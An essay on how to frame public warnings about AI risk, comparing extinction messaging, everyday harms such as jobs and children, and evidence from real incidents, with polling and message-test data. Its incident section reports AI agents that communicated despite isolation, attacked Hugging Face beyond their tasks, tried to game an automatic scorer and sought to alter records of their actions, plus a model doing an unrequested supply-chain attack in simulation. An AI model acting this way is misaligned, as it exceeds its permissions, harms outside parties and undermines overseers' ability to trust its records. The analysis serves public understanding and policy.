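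Proposing a weak remedy may also make the threat less believable. SB 1047 was a California bill that, in Soares's description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had urged the people drafting it to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. Soares thinks asking for so little hurt the bill, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He notes that prominent politicians talked about AI regulation as a matter of competition with China or of protecting established companies. A friend who had helped write the bill thought instead that it was slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had asked for less. Soares admits that each of them could interpret the same events to fit what they already believed.

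ControlAI's own results don't support the argument very well. In its UK statement, ControlAI opens with extinction but asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which is far short of the international ban it wants. Lawmakers who signed had heard about the worst outcome and still endorsed a fairly conventional remedy. An amendment that a cross-party group of MPs proposed in March 2026, with ControlAI's help, better matches the scale of the threat. It would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote about it in May.

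A warning about jobs might also make people more receptive to warnings about extinction than ControlAI expects. A writer on the AI Impacts blog regards AI unemployment and AI extinction as "basically the same issue", because in both cases more capable machines leave people less able to get resources and influence. A worker who fears that AI will do everything better than humans has already accepted the first step of the argument that AI could cause extinction. They might go on to support a ban, or settle for retraining and a better pension. Neither the AI Impacts argument nor ControlAI's experience shows which is more common.

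### A warning that nobody believes

An accurate warning is ineffective if its audience doesn't believe it. A parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian who had heard about the risks was confident that a company's board would stop any system that was too dangerous. Neither would have been persuaded by the expected-loss calculation, because they didn't accept the probability it uses. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* raises a related concern, that protests against future superintelligence "can only rally so many people".

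Miotti and colleagues reply that the main obstacle is ignorance. In more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, they found that no one had ever explained extinction risk to most of them. They blame experts who worry about extinction in private but talk about something else in public. Their example is Altman, who once wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a US senator asked whether he had jobs in mind when he wrote that, Altman didn't correct the senator and talked about employment. If the people who know most about a danger avoid mentioning it, politicians can reasonably conclude that it isn't serious.

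Open support from an insider gets attention. Axios reports that Coxon's warning became far more explosive once Hubinger backed it, although many people took Hubinger's post for a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. Hubinger's job made him a better witness to what AI researchers believe, but it also gave people a reason to distrust him.

### The problem with starting from self-improvement

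A communicator who leads with self-improvement has to persuade people of a forecast as well as a danger. The critic in Persuasion rejects the forecast, arguing that almost all real processes reach a point where no further improvement is possible, and that computers have been helping to write their own programs for decades. The historical comparison is weak, because translating a programmer's instructions into machine code is very different from deciding which experiment to run next. AI could also level off well above human ability. But nobody knows how fast self-improvement would go or where it would stop, and a warning that begins with it makes both sound settled.

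If AI progress slows, people who remember a warning about runaway self-improvement may decide that all of it was a false alarm, including the part about loss of control. But a system could escape its operators' control without first designing a better version of itself.

If people do accept the forecast, the distraction argument applies again. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes this argument about funding, citing grants that OpenAI has offered since 2023 for research on superhuman AI. Proponents of the forecast also say that people must act before superintelligence arrives, much as MIRI's staff think a convincing demo would come too late. They may well be right, but this leaves ordinary listeners with no obvious way to check the warning. Communicators can avoid some of these problems by leading with loss of control and presenting self-improvement as one thing that could make it happen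 sooner.

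## The case for starting with everyday harms

Trippenbach, Scala and their co-authors doubt that opening a campaign with extinction will ever attract most people. In their 2025 paper, they point out that extinction warnings had three years of prominent coverage without producing a mass movement. They plan to build public pressure over jobs and children first, then use it to win rules that also cover catastrophic risk.

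They want a movement because they expect the technology industry to get its way without one. When they wrote, the Trump administration favoured faster AI development, and new political funds were following the cryptocurrency lobby's example and preparing to help elect legislators who would leave AI unregulated.

Their argument draws on a poll, a message test and three ideas from psychology. They acknowledge that they inferred the psychology from research on other subjects, and that they have no experiments showing that it explains how people respond to warnings about AI.

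### Reminders of death

Terror management theory, which dates from 1986, holds that people find the knowledge of their own death so frightening that they protect themselves by clinging to their culture's values and to a good opinion of themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention and then sets off these defences, so most people dismiss it. They suspect that people who already work on AI safety are unusually able to engage with such messages, which would explain why those people expect the messages to work on everyone else.

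In the standard experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something unpleasant but harmless, usually dental pain. After a few minutes of distraction, American participants read an essay criticising the United States and rate its author. According to the theory, those who wrote about death should judge the author more harshly. A 2010 review of 277 experiments on this and other reactions to reminders of death found an average effect of 0.75 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, report that correcting for this reduced the estimate to between 0.32 and 0.61.

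In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) report that 21 American labs repeated the experiment with more than 2,200 people. About half the labs followed a procedure developed with advice from the original researchers and the rest worked from the published method, but neither group found the effect. The timing may have affected the results, because the labs collected their data around the 2016 election, an unusual time to measure how Americans react to criticism of their country. *Many Labs 4* has critics, but most of the reanalyses in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* also counted against the effect.

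One failed replication used a prompt closer to an AI warning. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, ran five studies and found no overall effect. In the first, 47 of the 203 participants wrote about what would happen if "all human life suddenly comes to an end". Their responses did not differ reliably from those of people who wrote about dental pain. The group was small, and writing about the end of the world is different from hearing a scientist predict it, but the study found no sign that thinking about extinction makes people defensive.

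A more modest claim of the theory has better support. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, found across 22 labs that writing about death makes people think about death. Participants completed word fragments such as COFF_ _, which could become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words, but at most about 0.2 more per person. The effect was strongest immediately after the writing task. This timing is a problem for Trippenbach and colleagues, because many terror management researchers expect people to suppress thoughts of death at first, and that is the part of the theory that most resembles dismissing a warning.

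People may still avoid talking about death for ordinary reasons, as cancer patients and their families often do, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. But an extinction warning doesn't always put people off. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard talk and discussion about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. However, all 89 had chosen to attend, and Trippenbach and colleagues worry mainly about people who wouldn't.

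### Growth that people underestimate

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to treat accelerating growth as if it followed a straight line. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every month. After a year it will be 4,096, but someone who expects it to keep adding 1 a month, as it did in the first month, will predict 13. Trippenbach and colleagues think this bias makes recursive self-improvement hard to believe, since people who hear that AI will speed up AI research still picture steady progress. Their example is *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress that briefly got media attention but, in their view, felt too unrealistic to move the public.

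The evidence for exponential growth bias is much stronger than the evidence for terror management. According to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, researchers have documented the bias since the 1970s, even among people with advanced training in mathematics.

But communicators can reduce the bias without changing the subject. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that people tended to see the early spread of COVID-19 as linear, and that correcting this mistake increased their support for distancing. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* recommends telling people how long cases take to double instead of giving a daily growth rate. Most participants expected other people to underestimate the growth but still underestimated it themselves,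 so knowing about the bias wasn't enough to prevent it.

Someone warning about self-improving AI could borrow this advice, but forecasts of self-improvement have no record comparable to the case counts epidemiologists could show people. The bias has little to do with a biological attack, which could kill millions without runaway progress in AI. It might also affect warnings about jobs, if AI takes over work at an accelerating rate.

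### Dangers with no link to one's own life

The self-reference effect is the finding that people remember information better when they have related it to themselves. For example, people are more likely to recall the word "stubborn" if they have considered whether it describes them than if they have only considered what it means. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on this going back to 1977, but they go beyond this evidence about memory when they conclude that people won't engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. A person could forget a warning about extinction sooner than one about their own job and still have found the extinction warning convincing.

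They combine this with the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In August 2025, news outlets reported on a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Google searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply, and so did searches for "AI regulation". Searches for "AI regulation" had stayed close to zero through the 2023 extinction statement, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed, and that year's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political action. Still, the contrast suggests that one family's story made more people curious about regulation than the extinction statement did.

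*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for them. They list it among the films that successfully mobilised the public, even though it was about mass death. They explain that many viewers remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and so could relate nuclear war to something real. That is plausible, and it supports the idea that people need a point of reference. But the film's success also weakens the terror management argument, because thoughts of death evidently didn't stop those viewers from engaging.

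### What the polls add

The June 2025 poll covered the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 57 percent of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 52 percent worried about their child befriending an AI and 69 percent about their child having a romantic relationship with one. Only 31 percent of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average.

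Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several forces making life more pressured and less secure, rather than as a separate problem. It bothers them most when they already feel that the system works against them. In focus groups, people talked about respect and being replaceable as well as about wages. A campaign on jobs can therefore draw on these concerns and not only on unemployment figures, which were low in the United States at the time.

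The percentages alone don't justify leading with everyday harms, though. In the polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, concern about losing control of AI is about as common as concern about relationships. The argument has to be that worry about jobs and children is more likely to make people act than worry about losing control.

AI may also be more salient now than in that poll, where it ranked low. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The survey covered different countries from the earlier poll and asked about the future, so the two results don't establish a trend. But if AI has become a leading concern, campaigners have less need of everyday harms to get people's attention, and deciding how to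 use that attention becomes more important.

### The message test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

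Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction drew modest interest. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six.

Everyday harms did not always outperform catastrophic ones. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality and mental health, both harms that people experience now. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and Trippenbach and colleagues think world events may have raised their score. Even so, the result suggests that people respond much more readily to some catastrophes than to others, perhaps because a weapon is a familiar object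 that somebody has to use, while extinction by AI has no such familiar cause.

Personal relevance also doesn't fully explain the ranking. People aged 65 and over responded especially strongly to messages about jobs, though many of them have presumably retired. Messages about children came second among people without children. Respondents were probably thinking about their families or the kind of society they wanted. If so, warnings about strangers and future generations may be more effective than the self-reference argument implies.

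### How to read a best-worst score

The method is called best-worst scaling, or maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). In a hypothetical survey, 100 people see the same four messages and each picks the best and the worst. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of "worst" picks from the number of "best" picks, then divide the result by the number of times people saw it.

| Message | Best | Worst | Score |
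|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 50 | 10 | +0.40 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
| Weapons | 15 | 20 | −0.05 |
| Extinction | 5 | 55 | −0.50 |

If someone picks jobs as the best message and extinction as the worst, the researcher knows which message they prefer in five of the six pairs, all except children against weapons. The method also prevents people from calling every message "very persuasive", a common problem when they rate messages one at a time. In the real test, each message appeared about 3,500 times, which is plenty for a comparison.

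However, the scores are only relative. In the example they add up to zero, so some messages must score badly even if all four are excellent. Suppose that in one town 60 percent of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 55 percent after reading about extinction. In another town, the figures are 60 percent and 2 percent. If people in both towns rank the messages in the same order, the two towns get identical scores, so a campaigner couldn't tell from the scores whether the extinction message works almost as well as the jobs message or hardly works at all. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk messages "fail to mobilize concern or action", but their evidence shows only that people found the other messages more compelling.

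The test also had no comparison group that saw no message, so it can't show whether a warning made people less willing to act. Dial tests, such as those by the research firm Engagious, record people's reactions as they listen to a message, without making them choose between messages. Neither method shows whether anyone later signs a petition. The October test also didn't measure whether people who liked the jobs message became more concerned about catastrophic risk, although the whole strategy depends on that change.

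An average can also hide a committed minority. In the invented example, five people chose extinction as the best message. If those five would spend their weekends campaigning, they might help an organisation more than 50 people who would sign a petition about jobs and do nothing more.

The wording may also have affected the results. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered its theme's average, which was zero without it. With only three messages per theme, one or two weak ones could have lowered the existential risk theme's average as well, but a complete reversal is unlikely because that theme did poorly across most groups.

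The researchers' affiliations give some reason for caution. They work for the Seismic Foundation (a non-profit), the Centre for Future Generations (a think tank) and Blue State (a campaign agency). The press release for Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which presented the five-country poll, emphasised that people expected AI to make their lives worse in "deeply personal ways" and identified the groups closest to taking civic action. It appeared three months before the message test, so the researchers were testing an approach that the foundation already favoured. But they are worried about extinction and had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last in the test.

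The date of the test also matters, because it took place about two months after the publicity over Raine's death. People in focus groups repeatedly mentioned him and Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who also died by suicide. If familiar examples helped the messages about children, later examples, such as the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, both in 2026, could help messages about loss of control. The availability heuristic implies that the messages might rank differently if the test were repeated today.

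### From jobs and children to wider rules

Trippenbach and colleagues use suicides linked to chatbots to explain how everyday concerns could lead to rules on catastrophic risk. Public anger over the deaths puts pressure on legislators, who could require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect whistleblowers. Once a regulator has the staff and legal powers to inspect chatbots for their effects on teenagers, a later law could have it inspect models for dangerous biological knowledge.

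Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that legislators might respond with only narrow measures, such as age limits, parental controls or content warnings, which would calm the public without building any wider capacity to regulate AI. A ban on companion chatbots for children could be a good law and still have no bearing on an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Companies might also fight back by portraying the whole subject as a moral panic.

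The problem is worse for jobs, the theme that did best in the test. A model could pass every safety test and audit and still replace half the staff of a call centre, and retraining those workers would not reduce catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, often because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. Harm to children may be the better opening theme, despite its lower score, because it leads more directly to a demand that companies make their products safe.

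Even the audience that Trippenbach and colleagues consider easiest to mobilise doesn't respond only to personal concerns. World Guardians, one of their two priority groups, are fairly affluent, politically active people who tend not to feel that AI threatens their own jobs, so opening with jobs would probably be a mistake with them. In this group, 57 percent worry about AI making decisions in war, compared with 49 percent who worry about it replacing human relationships.

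The strategy could also damage trust. Some parents recruited to protect children from chatbots may feel used if the campaign later asks them to support a treaty on superintelligence. Soares's complaint about people who argue for issues they privately consider secondary applies here, and anyone can read the published strategy. People may already be inclined to question motives. In the poll, 42 percent believed AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent believed they did. Nobody has measured whether people would be as suspicious of campaigners.

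A campaign can reduce this risk by being open about the connection from the start. Trippenbach and colleagues advise presenting each everyday harm as evidence that AI needs broader regulation, which doesn't require anyone to hide a fear of extinction. A speaker could begin with a teenager harmed by a chatbot, explain that the developer couldn't reliably control its behavior, and say that the same problem would be far more dangerous in a more capable system. This is honest as long as the speaker also cares about the teenager.

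Advocates of starting with everyday harms answer the worry about narrow laws by arguing that public concern about AI itself gives legislators room to act. While AI ranks low among voters' priorities, a politician who takes on the industry makes powerful enemies and gains few votes. Once many voters care about AI, even for different reasons, opposing the companies becomes less risky and a broad law can satisfy several groups at once. The advocates compare this to environmental policy, where campaigns on air quality, biodiversity and energy security gradually merged into a single political cause, though they offer the comparison as a guide to thinking and not a prediction.

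The environmental example shows that separate worries can combine, but those worries shared remedies, such as burning less coal. A campaign that specifically asks for testing and audits has a reasonable chance of making progress on both chatbot safety and catastrophic risk, while one that only raises alarm about jobs leaves legislators to choose the remedy.

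## The case for leading with demonstrated incidents and misuse

Forlini's request for "receipts" suggests another way to open a warning, which is to start with something that AI systems, or people using them, have already done. The speaker then discusses larger dangers only as far as that evidence allows. The opening event could be a break-in at a software company or a result from a government test, as long as a reporter or legislator can check that it happened. It doesn't have to be close to home, though it would for Trippenbach and colleagues.

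### Capabilities and pathways

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal make a similar case. They claim no special knowledge of AI, but have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from predictions of apocalypse. They learned from that work to ask what steps would lead to a catastrophe and what assumptions lie behind the numbers. They usually find that a new risk is a lot like the old ones, and that sensible remedies are easier to find than either side admits.

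They want less discussion of machine consciousness. They doubt that AI is close to having motives of its own, but software can do terrible damage without them, and critics have used loose talk about what machines desire to dismiss the whole danger. They also think extinction is the wrong standard, because a danger can be large enough to deserve attention whether or not anyone survives it. They cite a 2025 study by RAND, a research organisation, that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, even though hundreds of millions of people could die.

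Their objection to the idea of misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human intentions, is weaker. They call it incoherent because people describe a model as misaligned both when it obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to cheat. But these judgments are consistent, just as it is consistent to expect pharmacists to fill valid prescriptions and refuse forged ones.

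Demonstrated events also give officials something they can explain to the public. Arvind Narayanan and his co-author argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that a government needs to justify costly decisions, and can't do so with a probability that no validated method produced. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) sees a partial solution in a project that estimates the chance of AI causing disasters of various sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People can score forecasts of the smaller disasters after the event, unlike forecasts of human extinction, and perhaps learn something about the larger ones. This works only if the small and large disasters have similar causes, so a good record of predicting losses from AI scams would be little help in judging the risk of an engineered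 pandemic.

*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, published in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that analysts should judge demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately. In 1942, physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found that it could not, and tested the bomb three years later. The article calls for similar discipline in assessing a September 2026 warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

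The 1942 example only partly supports leading with incidents. The physicists investigated a catastrophe before anyone had built a bomb, so they had no incident to start from. They also had equations that could settle the question, and nobody has equivalent equations for a swarm of AI agents.

### The Hugging Face break-in

There is now a well-documented incident of loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised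 in their written reasoning that this was outside their assigned tasks.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI to investigate. They found that many of the agents had been given impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test, and had looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions because they expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, though as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

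The investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR states that the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators also acknowledge worrying that their account might discourage companies from letting outsiders in again.

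People who accept these facts disagree about what they mean. A columnist at TechCentral.ie sees software imitating hacker games and blames appalling security. The Breakthrough writers point out that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its commercial products. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* presents the attack as a glimpse of how a smarter system might come to treat people as obstacles, but calls that fear speculation for now.

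These readings are more compatible than they sound. Training that rewarded cheating would explain why the agents cheated, but a more capable system could learn the same habit in the same way. The Breakthrough writers compare tests like this to test flights, which push an aircraft until something fails. But this failure was a different kind of accident because it affected Hugging Face, which was not part of the test.

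The incident still falls short of full loss of control, which requires that operators cannot stop the system. Activity on the message board declined after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended at once. A communicator can safely open by saying that hundreds of AI agents attacked a real company although nobody had told them to, but saying that they wanted power or had resisted being switched off would go beyond the evidence.

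### Cyberattacks and self-improvement

Some of the best evidence on cyberattacks comes from government testers. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

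A simulation with the safeguards off shows what a model can do, which may be very different from what a criminal could get out of the public version. It also isn't really misuse, so a communicator who wants examples of misuse can turn to cases with human culprits. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* lists several that Anthropic has disclosed, including Iran's use of its AI to attack American ships and China's use of it to monitor Uyghurs. GZERO classes these as "crisis risks", which could cause panic and deaths without ending civilisation, and which call for regulation and "not bunkers". The evidence comes from the company whose product was involved, so reporters often can't check it independently.

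The evidence on AI self-improvement consists of figures and includes no incident. By Anthropic's own measure, its Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

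Both findings can be true. If a research project takes 100 days and AI instantly does the work that used to fill 26 of them, the project still takes 74 days, which is about 1.35 times the old pace. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace. This is only a rough guide, because leading a quarter of the work isn't the same as saving a quarter of the time. A communicator can truthfully open with the jump from 1 to 26 percent, but a loop that keeps speeding up is still a forecast. Big Technology similarly calls self-improving AI "a research goal, and not an inevitability".

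### Biology as a test of the approach

Warnings about bioweapons show how hard it can be to say what has been demonstrated. The largest trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory found no significant effect on its main measure, and experts disagree about how reassuring that result is.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters switched off, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025, with safety training but no scientific instruction. Their tasks stood in for the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people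 in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned it around success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. Because so few people succeeded, they calculate that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. In an analysis added after seeing the results, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate is wide, from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

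Experts had expected a much bigger effect. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and the virologists' median was 40 percent. This should worry communicators who rely on expert opinion to support a bioweapons warning. But when the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Many of them evidently thought that beginners' lab skills were only part of the danger.

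RAND's Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that reassuring assessments may create a false sense of security. They worked with models from 2024 and wrote before the results of Hong and colleagues' trial appeared. They dispute the assumption that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, meaning hands-on skill that is hard to put into words. As evidence, they cite a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training. They also questioned three AI models about making a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. But making explosives is different from making a virus, and nobody in their study tried to follow the guidance in a laboratory, the step at which most of the trial's participants failed.

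Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, takes the opposite view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She notes that people have predicted since the 1980s that new technology would let amateurs make biological weapons. When the Soviet Union moved production of its anthrax weapon to a plant in Kazakhstan, the staff there had detailed instructions and samples but still needed five years and a visit from the weapon's designers to produce it. She adds that a dangerous microbe is not yet a weapon, and that a beginner can't tell when an AI model's advice is wrong.

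The models in the trial often gave wrong advice. RAND staff and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) conclude from this review that missing hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Software updates can correct bad advice but can't give users hands-on skill, so if bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date. It would take another laboratory trial to find out, and nobody had published one with 2026 models by early October.

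A communicator who leads with biology should say when the evidence was gathered. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk (2024)* concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with having the internet. That was a fair summary of the evidence at the time, but quoting it as a finding about current models would be a mistake. An accurate warning, though unlikely to make a headline, might be that the AI of mid-2025 did not clearly help beginners, that newer models give better advice, and that nobody knows how much difference this makes in a laboratory.

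The Axios article that opens with a killer pathogen is much easier to remember. It has a villain, a method and an outbreak, and it supports them with expert estimates. The 272 researchers in the survey it cites put the chance that AI-enabled weapons cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 12 percent, even with efforts to reduce the risk. That is far above the 0.3 percent that Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the 12 percent covers several years, more kinds of weapon and purely financial disasters. The article describes a concrete scenario that has not happened, and readers could easily mistake it for one that has been demonstrated.

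### The four threats compared

| Threat | What has been shown | What is still inferred | Does it need a human culprit? | Remedy it suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI leads a growing share of one company's research, by its own count | That progress will keep accelerating beyond human control | No | Monitoring or slowing automated AI research | How anyone gets hurt |
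| Loss of control | Hundreds of agents attacked a company without instructions to do so | That agents could resist all attempts to stop them | No, though careless developers can contribute | Secure testing and independent investigations | Harm from AI that works as intended, such as lost jobs |
| Cyberattack | A model attacked forbidden targets in simulation | How much damage real attackers could do with models that have safeguards | Usually | Fixing software flaws and restricting access to the strongest tools | Harm that involves no break-in, such as biased decisions |
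| Biological attack | Models give increasingly accurate advice, but beginners gained little in a trial | That an attacker could get from advice to an outbreak | Yes | Screening DNA orders, blocking dangerous requests and preparing vaccines | AI acting without a human attacker |

Threats from human misuse are probably easier to explain, because people already know what hackers and terrorists do. They also have remedies that don't depend on anyone's opinion of machine intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND recommends several layers of protection against AI-assisted weapons, including restricting access to models, screening materials and detecting misuse. The article also reports that the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

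None of that would have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. After the break-in, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether an agent had tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, and legislators have little reason to fund one if the public hears only about terrorists.

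### What this approach costs

Publicity about an attack may help the next attacker. An information hazard is true information that can cause harm when it spreads, and biology has many of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors, the technical obstacles they face and AI safety assessments remains confidential to prevent misuse. Before releasing their trial, Hong and colleagues had a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publishing it.

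A general account of the Hugging Face break-in is less likely to help an attacker, since nobody could repeat the attack just from knowing how many agents were involved. But the details that would convince a sceptic that a biological threat is real are often the ones that would help someone carry it out. If a communicator leaves those details out, the audience has to take the threat on trust, which leading with evidence was supposed to avoid.

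The language of security may also encourage governments to keep more secrets. Nathan Sears, a political scientist, argued that treating an existential threat as a national security matter can make it worse. He thought that each country's survival increasingly depends on what other countries do, as a member of his dissertation committee explains in *We're all going to die?*. A government that regards AI mainly as a weapon has good reason to hide its own test results and distrust those of its rivals. But the change of language doesn't make secrecy inevitable, since the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and still publishes its testers' findings.

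Waiting for a demonstration can also mean acting too late. A co-author of the biology trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that the trial took four people more than a year to set up, and that AI companies launched four leading models while it was running. The co-author thinks companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good safeguards take months to build. A communicator who waits for proof could also be too late, because the first clear proof that AI can help start a pandemic might come from an actual pandemic.

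Harms that build up slowly may never produce an incident to lead with. TechCentral.ie's columnist complains that nobody cares about the "boring, slow motion disaster" of lost jobs, wasted resources and wealth concentrated among the already rich. Harford argues more broadly that the most dangerous risks are those people stop watching because they are worrying about something else. A hiring program might reject thousands of qualified applicants without any single event that a newspaper could report. Sometimes an audit or a lawsuit provides one, as the Raine family's lawsuit did for chatbots, but somebody has to suspect the harm and have the money to pursue it.

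## Does worry about catastrophe reduce worry about present harms?

Harford's concern about risks that people stop watching is close to the distraction hypothesis, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed people alarming headlines about AI and then asked them about the harms it causes now. The headlines generally did not distract people from those harms, although a few of the results are less clear-cut than the title implies.

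### Three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, on 1 February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

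The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a few lines of introductory text. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect people's reactions.

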